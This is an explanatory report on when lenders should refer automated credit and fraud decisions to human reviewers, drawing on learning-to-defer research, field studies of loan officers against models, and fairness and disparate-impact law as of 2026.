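The table uses the same reviewer error rates for every applicant, but a real system should account for differences between applicants. An underwriter is more likely to be right about the nurse than about the average applicant, because her payslips explain the fall in her income, so the gain from referring her is more than $19. The table also counts only the lender's costs. A wrongful refusal may cost the applicant far more than $600, and a lender that counted this would refer more of the people it now refuses.

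When more cases are worth reviewing than reviewers can handle, the lender should rank them by M − H − R and work down from the top. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that this kind of rule is optimal for any fixed model and any cap on the share of cases that people handle. Their policy refers a case to a person when the model's expected loss minus the person's is above a threshold, which rises as the cap tightens. Because their cap limits the share of cases rather than review time, it makes sense to rank cases by gain per minute if some take longer than others.

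The rule can therefore leave a very uncertain case with the model if a person would be just as likely to get it wrong. It can also justify using people when the model is better on average. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues tested this in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), using eye photographs for diagnosing a complication of diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and an algorithm on about 4%. Dividing the images between them, and using the doctors' freed time for extra opinions on the images left to them, cut the error rate to about 3.5%.

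Lenders will find M and H harder to estimate than the researchers did. A panel of specialists can settle what an eye photograph shows, but a lender can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can estimate the model's errors fairly well for approved loans, but for refusals it has to extrapolate from similar borrowers. Estimating H also requires records of what each reviewer decided and how the loans turned out.

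### Adjusting referrals to the backlog

A referral also delays every case behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in its rule for referring questions to a person. The system refers a question when the expected cost of a language model's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected cost of lengthening the queue, so the threshold depends on how many cases are already waiting. In a version of the model where reviewers finish at most one case per period, the total cost of waiting while they clear a queue of *b* cases is proportional to *b*(*b* + 1), so doubling the queue from 10 to 20 cases nearly quadruples that cost.

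Lykouris and Weng similarly conclude that a fixed band overloads reviewers on some days and leaves them with spare time on others, because the number of borderline cases and the number of available staff both change from day to day. A lender could therefore narrow the credit band during a holiday rush and widen it afterwards. But it should set limits on that adjustment in advance, because otherwise whether the nurse gets a review depends on the week she applies.

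Saketos and colleagues also address a problem with any rule that learns from reviews. Reviews show whether the model was right only on the cases the system refers. If a few early reviews make the model look accurate on some type of case, the system stops referring that type and the mistake goes undetected. Their algorithm therefore uses the lowest plausible estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviews. They tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions and assumed that the human expert is always right, which no lender should assume about its underwriters.

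### Tests on fraud data

Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, has run two sets of tests on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications based on real ones. About 1.1% are fraudulent, close to the example lender's 1%. The decision is similar to a lender's, since the bank accepts or refuses each application, though opening an account isn't the same as borrowing.

In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) created 50 synthetic fraud analysts, whose chance of a mistake depended on the details of each application. The fraud model caught 57.9% of frauds at a false alarm rate of 5%. The researchers tested different ways of sharing cases between the model and the analysts in 300 scenarios that varied in how many analysts were absent and how many cases each could take. They scored each method by its losses, counting a missed fraud as about 19 times as bad as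 refusing an honest applicant.

The model alone had a loss of 918. A simple alternative was to refuse the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, give the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts reached capacity, and accept the rest. When analysts could take 20% of applications, this rule cut the loss by 18%, to about 753. Two more elaborate methods, which predicted each analyst's mistakes and assigned cases accordingly, had losses of about 780. The researchers suggest that the data contained too few frauds to show which analysts tended to miss them.

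When the analysts' capacity rose from 20% to 50% of applications, the simple rule's loss fell only from 753 to 746, less than the variation between runs. The extra cases had low fraud scores, so they contained little fraud.

In the later tests, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, got better results from predicting analysts' mistakes. Their method, DeCCaF, works in three steps:

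1. One model estimates the probability that a flagged application is fraudulent.
2. Another learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a given application. It needs only one analyst's decision per case, which is all that most lenders have.
3. An optimisation program takes a whole batch and assigns each case to the model or to an analyst, so that the expected cost of errors is as low as possible and nobody exceeds their capacity.

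The researchers tested teams of nine synthetic analysts in six scenarios, which combined two false alarm rates with three assumptions about the cost of errors. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. One scenario had a 5% false alarm rate and assumed that a missed fraud costs about 18 times as much as a wrongful refusal. When a model decided every flagged application in that scenario, its errors cost as much as 4.6 missed frauds per 100 applications. Sharing the applications at random between the model and the analysts reduced this to 4.0, and DeCCaF reduced it to 3.4. In another scenario, where wrongful refusals cost very little, DeCCaF did no better than random sharing.

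The share of flags that were correct also fell from about 11% at a false alarm rate of 5% to about 6% at a rate of 15%.

These tests are good evidence about how to divide work among analysts who differ in known ways, but weak evidence that real analysts reduce losses, because the researchers designed every synthetic analyst in the 2024 tests to have a lower average cost than refusing all flagged applications. The researchers also warn that such a system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose results would then look worse than their colleagues'. They propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

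Selection may also affect how well people judge the cases they receive. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), Pesenti, Teso and colleagues asked 226 people to sort pictures of galaxies into two types. People whose queue consisted mostly of one type were less accurate on that type than people with a balanced queue. The researchers think the participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers. If fraud analysts react the same way to a queue in which 86% of applicants are honest, they will wrongly confirm more flags on honest applicants. Trained analysts may not behave like volunteers looking at galaxies, but lenders can easily tell them that only about one flag in seven is right.

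### Applicants with thin files

Some applicants have thin files, meaning the lender has little data about them. They may be young, have recently arrived in the country, or belong to a group that banks used to turn away. The model's predictions are less certain for these applicants, so a lender that refers uncertain cases to a person will refer theirs more often.

Suppose 1,000 of the example lender's applicants have thin files, and it refers 300 of them for credit review, along with 625 of the other 9,000. A thin-file applicant is then about four times as likely to be referred (30% against 7%). With a two-week backlog, the applicants who are referred wait two weeks for an answer that most others get in seconds. Their result also depends more on which underwriter picks up the file. Some will benefit, as the nurse did, because a person can consider facts that the model lacks, but the lender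 can't assume that this makes up for the delay.

Sargeant and colleagues examine this problem under the UK's Equality Act, using a hypothetical consumer credit case. They argue that an uncertainty threshold is probably not direct discrimination, because it doesn't treat anyone differently on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It could be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender would then have to show that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing wrongful refusals. A court would also ask whether a less discriminatory method was available.

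They suggest that the lender instead recalibrate the model so that its probabilities are accurate within each group, use different thresholds for different groups, or show the reviewer the model's prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. The warning is better than hiding the prediction, the practice they criticise most, but it doesn't shorten the wait. To use separate thresholds, the lender must know who belongs to which group, and many lenders don't have that information. Recalibration looks like the best place to start because it removes referrals caused by a fault in the model. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents another option, an algorithm that adjusts an existing model to meet limits on both the share of cases it leaves undecided and the disparities between groups.

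A model can be confidently wrong about a group of applicants, and a lender that refers only uncertain cases to a reviewer will miss those errors. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. When the models declined to decide uncertain cases, average accuracy on the rest improved, but the worst-served group gained less than the others and in one dataset became worse off. In a language task, when the model decided only the half of cases it was surest of, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. None of the datasets concerned credit, but the same kind of error could easily arise in lending. For example, a model that has learned to treat gaps in employment as a sign of trouble might confidently refuse parents returning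 from leave.

Fraud models can also raise more false alarms for some groups than for others. In the 2023 Feedzai tests, the model tended to wrongly flag applicants aged 50 and over at about three times the rate for younger applicants. Sending cases to the synthetic analysts under the simple rule slightly widened the gap.

### Signs that the selection is failing

A growing backlog is the easiest sign to spot that too many applications are being sent to reviewers. If 1,500 cases arrive each month and reviewers finish 1,300, then after six months 1,200 applicants are waiting, almost a month's work. Many of the good applicants will have borrowed elsewhere.

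The backlog can also stay level because reviewers are rushing, so managers need to track the minutes spent on each case. If referrals rise from 1,500 to 2,000 and the lender still has six reviewers, the average time available per case falls from about 29 minutes to 22. Managers should track fraud flags and credit cases separately, since a larger share of quick cases would also lower the average.

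The most serious sign of a problem is that errors are concentrated in applications nobody reviews. Suppose a lender finds that it paid out 20 fraudulent loans in a month, 12 of which the system approved without referring them to a reviewer. Even perfect reviewers could have stopped only the other eight. To stop the 12, the lender has to change the fraud screen or the selection rule. It should make the same comparison for defaults, and separately for applicants with thin files (little credit history), who may be waiting longer even when the average wait looks fine.

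How often underwriters override the system is a better test of the referral rule than the share of applications referred. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, points out that this share gives no information about what happens to the referred cases. If underwriters almost never change the outcome for applicants between 5% and 6%, the lender can probably narrow the band and use their time elsewhere. If they often change it between 11% and 12%, and the loans they approve perform well, the system is probably refusing good borrowers just above 12%. Before narrowing the band, the lender should check that underwriters had enough time to disagree with the system, because rushed reviewers also rarely override it.

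## Whether reviewers improve on the model's decisions

Reviewers sometimes make better lending decisions than a model, but a lender can't assume they will. In two studies of business credit, people who could adjust a model's recommendation improved the results on average. In two other studies, of car loans and small-business loans, a model did better than people deciding without one. In a large European experiment on discrimination, reviewers did not remove the bias of a model that favoured men and Germans.

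### Loan officers who interview the applicant

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small-business owners. Loan officers decided every application until 2020, and an automated system decided them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more, and it wanted to lend to a wider range of businesses.

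The company's model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan. It also recommends an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes, together with the employee who took the application. The officer then makes the final decision and records the reasons.

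The researchers compared the terms 24 officers set on 18,490 loans they approved in 2024 with the model's terms. On average, the officers approved a credit limit of 161,846 yuan, against the model's 126,947. They charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2% and gave borrowers about 25 months to repay instead of 17. Average profit was 13,153 yuan a loan, against an estimated 12,109 under the model's terms, a gain of 1,044 yuan, or about 9%.

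The officers still made about 43% of the loans less valuable. Their average gain per loan was only 0.2% of the amount borrowed. Their worst decisions lost more than their best ones gained, and even after the researchers capped the most extreme results, the effects ranged from a loss of 23.6% of the amount borrowed to a gain of 11.4%.

The model had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans in the sample. These loans earned less than those that both the model and the officer approved, which suggests that the model's refusals were informative even when the officer had reason to override them.

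### What helped and harmed the officers' decisions

The researchers looked for soft information in the comments that officers wrote to justify their decisions. One officer, for example, explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. The researchers also recorded circumstances that might distort an officer's judgment. The table gives their estimates in yuan per 100,000 yuan borrowed, compared with loans that lack the feature.

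| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's comment is unusually long | 25% | +370 |
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | 13% | +460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| Comment discusses the prospects of the business | 14% | +220 |
| A client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34% | +220 |
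| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1,000 |
| Officer is behind colleagues on number of approvals | 41% | −700 |
| Employee who took the application works in a remote area | 13% | −600 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,470 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had already processed | 18% | −480 |
| Approval came at a peak hour | 26% | −230 |
| Approval came just before or after a public holiday | 5% | −380 |

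Personal ties and targets harmed decisions more than any single type of soft information improved them. Officers may have known useful things about borrowers from their own province, but the harm from being lenient with them outweighed any benefit. Targets affected far more loans than personal ties did. The company displayed approvals on a large screen as they happened, and officers who were behind their colleagues made worse decisions. Personal ties did less harm after July 2024, when the company began to reward officers for loan quality as well as volume.

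The evidence on algorithm aversion is weaker because the researchers had to infer aversion from what officers did. They assumed that borrowers with other loans were complex cases in which officers should rely more on the model, and that a request for documents was a sign of distrust. Some officers did distrust the model, and one told the researchers that officers with over ten years' experience had better judgment. But an officer who asks for bank statements may have noticed something odd, and Colorado's definition of a meaningful review requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence like this. The effect of document requests was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed all the factors together, so a lender shouldn't use this result to discourage reviewers from opening documents.

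The peak-hour and holiday results suggest that tired officers make slightly worse decisions. Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, found a similar problem at a large American credit union, where lending on soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy. According to MIT Sloan's summary of that research, soft information generally improved credit decisions. A reviewer therefore needs enough time to hear an applicant's explanation and judge it.

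### How reliable the profit estimate is

China's data protection law prevents the company from keeping information about applicants it refused, so Chen and colleagues could study only approved loans. They argue that this makes little difference because, by the company's account, officers rarely refuse anyone the model would approve. If officers refuse such applicants more often than the company says, the study leaves out some of their mistakes.

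The profit under the model's terms is also hypothetical, because nobody lent on those terms. In one example the researchers give, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest. The officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%, the borrower drew 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume the borrower would have drawn only half as much under the model's limit, which was half the size. The company would then have earned 3,491 yuan, so they credit the officer with the difference of 2,442.

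But a borrower who needed 100,000 yuan could have drawn all of it under the model's limit. The company would then have earned about 6,980 yuan at the model's higher rate, and the officer's decision would have cost it about 1,050 yuan. The researchers consider their assumption more realistic because borrowers with larger limits draw more. When they assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the model's decision, up to its limit, their results were much weaker. The harm from personal ties, remote employees and targets was still statistically significant, but only two of the five measures of soft information were. The study is therefore stronger evidence that bad incentives do harm than it is that interviews add profit.

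The researchers also assume that a borrower would have been equally likely to default on either set of terms. They couldn't test whether officers prevent defaults, because the company eventually recovers almost all the money it lends. It contacts borrowers' relatives and goes to court if necessary, and China has no personal bankruptcy. The profit figures leave out the officers' pay, including their pay for interviewing applicants they refused.

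### More freedom to adjust a credit limit

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment, which avoids the problem of a hypothetical comparison. The experiment concerned trade credit, in which a supplier lets a business customer pay later. The 428 suppliers subscribed to a service that used a neural network to score their customers and recommend a credit limit for each. In late 2018, a randomly chosen half received an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended limits. The others continued to see the recommendations without the slider.

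Suppliers with the slider departed from the recommendations more often or by larger amounts. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the others. These suppliers moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer large increases, without lending more overall.

Almost all of the improvement came from private companies that had no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The slider made no detectable difference for companies listed on the stock market or for private ones that used social media. The service already had other information about those companies, so the supplier had less to add. When several suppliers competed for a customer, the slider led to worse payment but more orders. Some suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to make a sale.

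This is stronger evidence that human judgment can help than the Chinese study, because suppliers were randomly given the slider. But it has limits. Many suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment tested the effect of giving people more freedom, not of involving them at all. The researchers followed payments for only two months, and Costello served on the advisory board of the company that ran the service. Suppliers also deal with their customers regularly, unlike an underwriter who has never met the applicant.

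### Where models did better than people

In *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), an automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable than those of human underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. A large American car lender had randomly assigned about two million applications to either the system or its underwriters, which resulted in about 140,000 loans. The system and the underwriters performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones.

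In a 2021 presentation of the study, Jansen and colleagues traced part of the gap to the underwriters' incentives. Car dealers choose among offers from several lenders, so an underwriter who wants to win the loan has a reason to offer good terms. This lender charged high-risk borrowers more, and required a special exception, if they borrowed over 125% of the car's value. Underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below that limit, where they could still make a competitive offer. Among loans just below the limit, the system's loans had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years.

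The second study also concerns a Chinese small-business lender, but this lender's officers had no model to help them between 2011 and 2015. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, compared the officers' decisions with those of a machine-learning model that used the same recorded data. In the 2020 version, Liu estimated that giving larger loans to the borrowers the model rated safest would have raised profit by at least 38%. This figure is also hypothetical, because the lender never applied the rule.

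Liu's explanation is that the officers used too little of the data. The model found 147 variables that helped predict repayment, while each officer relied on 25 to 56. Officers also overreacted to strikingly bad figures in a borrower's accounts. These figures did indicate risk, appearing for 28% of borrowers who defaulted and 16% of those who repaid, but officers cut these borrowers' loans by more than the risk justified. An underwriter could make the same mistake with an applicant whose income fell sharply during parental leave.

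The officers were better at finding new information. Liu measured soft information as the part of their decisions that the recorded data could not explain, and this part strongly predicted how the loans turned out. Officers also gathered more soft information after seeing a striking figure, because the figure gave them a reason to phone the borrower.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies that favour the model compare it with people deciding alone. The other two examine what people add when they already have a recommendation. As with the eye photographs, people can add value even when a model is better on average, so a lender can't conclude from the car-loan result that its reviewers are useless.

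People did worst on complex car loans but helped most with business customers about whom little was known. This apparent conflict may arise because a complex file contains many facts to weigh against each other, which models do well, while a supplier who knows an obscure customer has facts that the model lacks. The Chinese officers fit this pattern, since they added value when they explained an odd cash flow and lost it when a borrower owed several lenders.

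Review is likely to help an applicant who has little credit history on file but can show five years of debt repayments in another country. If the reviewer finds nothing new, they have to guess from the same few facts the model used.

Incentives also differed. Car underwriters wanted dealers to accept their offers, the Chinese officers had approval targets, and suppliers wanted orders. In each study, decisions got worse, at least as measured by loan repayment or profit, where these pressures were strongest.

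Liu's findings suggest another arrangement, in which people gather soft information and the model weighs it. Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort officers' comments into topics, so a lender could probably turn such comments into data for its credit model. None of the four studies tested this arrangement. Their most recent lending data is from 2024, and Chen and colleagues warn that the value of human review may change as AI improves.

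### An experiment on biased recommendations

Profit is one reason to employ reviewers. Another is that lawmakers expect them to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's research centre tested whether they do, and *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The researchers ran the experiment in 2023 in three steps:

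1. They recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. To imitate a job, each applicant added up numbers for five minutes. To imitate a loan, each received 100 units of money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.
2. They used the results to train two types of model to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with other data, such as age and income, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
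3. They asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose between 12 pairs of applicants. At random, participants received no recommendations, a fair model's or a generic model's. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and that the fair model was designed to avoid this. The warning seems to have had little effect, because participants were just as likely to follow one model as the other. Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model's recommendation.

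The recommendations still changed who benefited. Participants without a model favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women and Italians. Participants' stated preferences for certain types of applicant influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

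In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

This is good evidence that warning reviewers about a biased model isn't enough to make them correct it, but it doesn't show that reviewers can never do so. Participants saw only the information the models had, so they couldn't find a payslip or ask for an explanation, and they were choosing between strangers for a few euros. A bank reviewer with a full file has more information, but may also feel more pressure to follow the bank's system.

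### Bias in officers and bias in models

Human reviewers can add discrimination to lending decisions, although removing them wouldn't eliminate it. Campbell and colleagues identify a shared identity with the borrower as one source of bias in how loan officers interpret soft information. This is consistent with the losses on loans between people from the same Chinese province. Khoei's paper on consumer credit cites research by Howell and colleagues (2024) in which automated underwriting reduced discrimination.

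The American platform that Coots and colleagues audited had no officers to introduce such bias, yet its profits still differed by borrowers' race and gender. They compared profits because default rates can be misleading. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a 2% risk and most in another have an 8% risk, the second group will default more often even though the lender applied the same cutoff to both. But if the lender prices each loan correctly for its risk, both groups should be about equally profitable.

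The researchers also checked whether the gaps arose because some groups were better at shopping around. They estimated profits as if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and found similar gaps. Among borrowers paying the same interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than White borrowers. This supports the explanation that the model misjudged these groups' risk.

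Adding race and gender to the researchers' own version of the model corrected these errors. Approval rates would have risen by about 1.5 percentage points for women and fallen by about 3 points for Black borrowers, whose average interest rate would also have risen by 0.8 points. But lenders may not use race or gender in this way. The correction barely changed the model's overall accuracy, measured as the probability that it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. That probability was 66.5% without race and gender and 66.7% with them, so a lender that checked only this measure would have missed the errors.

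Reviewers could not have corrected the pattern either, even if they had known about it. An underwriter who lowered women's rates to compensate would be treating applicants differently because of their gender. The lender would have to change the model, for example by finding other data that explains the difference, and Coots and colleagues say it isn't clear what that data would be. Their test also covers only pricing, so it couldn't detect a lender that wrongly refused members of one group but charged approved borrowers fairly.

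### US rules on disparate impact

In 2026 the US government stopped treating this sort of pattern as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. US courts have distinguished disparate treatment, in which a lender intentionally uses a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and creditworthiness does not justify the practice. In April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the act, issued a final rule stating that the act does not cover disparate impact, which took effect on 21 July.

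Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has also removed disparate impact from its guidance.

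The change may not last. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most commenters opposed the rule (Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026). On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Theirs was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Lenders also can't be sure that courts will accept the bureau's reading of the act in other disputes (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

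The CFPB's rule doesn't amend the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and which courts have also read as prohibiting disparate impact. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The audited platform shows why lenders worry about this, because the only correction the researchers showed to work there used race and gender.

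For now, federal regulators are more likely to object to a reviewer's decisions than to those of a model that excludes race. If an underwriter writes that an applicant "seems like our kind of customer", the note could be direct evidence of intentional discrimination, whereas a biased risk estimate includes no such statement. A lender should still compare outcomes across groups, because state law or a court ruling could make it liable for unequal outcomes and mispriced loans lose money or customers.

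### Deferring too much and too little

The Chinese officers approved many applicants whom the model would have refused, and the European professionals often departed from their recommendations. Both findings are evidence against the argument, made by some critics of human review, that automation bias makes it useless because reviewers generally approve whatever the system recommends. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

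But people can ignore a model too often and still absorb its bias. The European participants rejected many recommendations that would have earned them money, yet the generic model shifted their choices against women. So a low rate of agreement with the model doesn't prove that reviewers are thinking independently. The fatigue results are also ambiguous. A tired officer may accept a recommendation without checking it or override it on a hunch, and the Chinese data doesn't show which happened.

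None of these studies tested a reviewer who confirms 60 refusals an hour without seeing any documents. The Chinese officers had half an hour with each applicant and full authority over the loan. A lender whose reviewers have only one minute and a reason code for each case can't cite these studies as evidence that its review works. Automation bias may well be the main problem for such a lender.

### What an override has to achieve

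Review adds value only if the overrides are good enough, and the lender can calculate how good they need to be. The example lender from earlier makes $600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on one that defaults, so approving an applicant is profitable on average only if the true risk of default is below about 10.7%.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers examine 1,000 applicants whom the model would refuse, each with an estimated 15% chance of default. If the model is right on average, 850 would repay and 150 would default. The reviewers approve only applicants who can document a good reason for their low income, such as parental leave that has ended.

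If 60% of the good borrowers and 30% of the future defaulters can do this, the reviewers approve 510 good loans and 45 bad ones. The lender earns $306,000, loses $225,000 and spends $30,000 on the reviews, so it gains $51,000. If half the future defaulters can produce the same evidence, the lender loses $375,000 on defaults and ends up $99,000 worse off than if it had refused everyone without review.

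The evidence therefore has to be much more common among people who will repay than among people who won't. Before the cost of review, an override of a refusal pays when

E > p / (1 − p) × L / G

where E is how many times more common the evidence is among good borrowers than among defaulters, p is the model's estimate of the risk, L is the loss on a default and G is the profit on a repaid loan. For the example lender, E has to be at least 1.5 at a risk of 15% and 3.6 at a risk of 30%. Payslips that show a return to full pay could meet that standard. A sincere promise to repay probably couldn't, because most people who later default would make the same promise.

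Reviewers also have to keep the model's decision when they have no such evidence. In the profitable version of the example, 340 good borrowers and 105 future defaulters have no documented explanation. If reviewers approved one in ten of these applicants to meet a target, or as a favour to people from their home town, the lender would lose about $32,000, or more than 60% of its gain.

These calculations cover only the lender's money. Reviewers could earn the lender the full $51,000 while accepting explanations more readily from people like themselves, and each decision might look reasonable on its own. To detect this bias, the lender has to compare how often reviewers override refusals for applicants from different groups who offer similar evidence.

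## Designing the reviewer's screen, procedure and incentives

A lender that wants reviewers to override the model only on good evidence has to decide what they see about each applicant, when they see the model's recommendation, what they write down and how it pays them. Researchers have tested several of these choices on loan decisions. The best design depends largely on whether reviewers can get information that the model doesn't have.

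### Showing the model's reasons

A lender can show reviewers which facts raised or lowered an applicant's score. Wang, Zhang and Lu, in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on loan applications to test whether this helps. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about each applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or didn't. In all four combinations, the evaluator first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision.

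The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of this and related research, showing the reasons increased the gain when evaluators had rich information and reduced it when they had little. This is probably because an evaluator with a full file can check a reason, while one with only a few figures has to accept or reject it without checking.

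In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons didn't disagree with it much more often, but they chose better cases to disagree on, especially those where the reasons contradicted each other. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in bad approvals, though disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

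In the nurse's file, for example, the model might count eight years at the same hospital in her favour and "unstable income" against her. A reviewer who notices this contradiction has a reason to open her payslips.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a similar result from a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators could not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large volume of information or only the machine's explanations. With both, they significantly reduced the default rate and narrowed gender gaps. The two experiments share two authors, so they are not fully independent evidence.

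Explanations can also change decisions in ways the lender didn't intend. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. This avoidance was weaker when the explanations looked purely financial or when Chan hid the borrowers' demographics. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate.

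A lender should show reviewers the reasons for an automated decision by default, rather than behind a button they can ignore. It should also give them someone to tell if the reasons suggest discrimination, because reviewers can't lawfully correct it case by case.

### An exact score or a coarse signal

Reviewers can misuse even an accurate score. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. An underwriter would make the second mistake by treating the nurse's low income and her 7% default risk as two separate warnings, because the model has already used her income to calculate the 7%.

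*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested a simple remedy, telling reviewers only whether the score is above or below a threshold. The participants were 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each specialist decided 50 applications based on real loans whose outcomes the researchers knew, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Each specialist worked under all five conditions in the table, in random order.

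| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 68% |
| The exact probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 67% |

The 50% signal was significantly better than every other condition, and the exact score was not significantly better than no score. With the 50% signal, specialists decided each application in 43 seconds, about 7% faster than with the exact score.

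Coarsening throws information away, so it can help only when reviewers misuse what it removes. Suppose an underwriter at the example lender distrusts the model and refuses anyone whose exact score is above 8%. If G is the profit on a repaid loan and L is the loss on a default, approving an applicant pays when the risk is below

t = G / (G + L)

For the example lender, t is still 10.7%. An applicant at 9% is worth approving, with an average profit of $96, but this underwriter refuses because their personal limit is 8%. Now suppose the screen shows only whether the risk is below 10.7%. The underwriter sees the same message for applicants at 6%, 7% and 9%, and approves all three because their average risk is 7.3%, which is under the 8% limit. The underwriter sees the opposite message for applicants at 11% and 12%, and still refuses them.

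Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best threshold for the signal is close to the one a lender would choose if it knew only the score. This holds if a small change in the threshold has little effect on how often reviewers follow the signal, and if the cases in which they follow it resemble the rest. The experiment used a threshold of 50% because the specialists earned the same for a correct approval as for a correct refusal. A lender should calculate its own threshold, since the signals at 30% and 70% did no better than showing nothing. Traffic-light colours set at round numbers for convenience could be just as ineffective.

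An important limitation for lenders is that the specialists in the experiment saw only facts that the model also had. They had nothing to add to the model, which alone would have been right 82% of the time, and the coarse signal reduced the harm they did. A reviewer who can phone the applicant may need to know how far the score is from the cutoff, because approving a riskier applicant takes stronger evidence. The distance matters little for the example lender's referrals, whose risks are all between 5% and 12%. Risks vary much more among refused applicants, so several bands would probably work better than two for them, although the experiment didn't test this.

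Evidence from outside lending also conflicts. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a study of people checking facts in which coarse signals did not improve on exact ones. But exact scores may be less informative than they look, because equally good models can score the same person differently. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) found in a college admissions experiment that such arbitrary differences barely changed experts' decisions.

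Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which display to use. At the end of the coarse-signal experiment, 69 specialists chose the exact score, 45 a two-way signal and 35 no help. Half of those who had performed best with a two-way signal chose the exact score.

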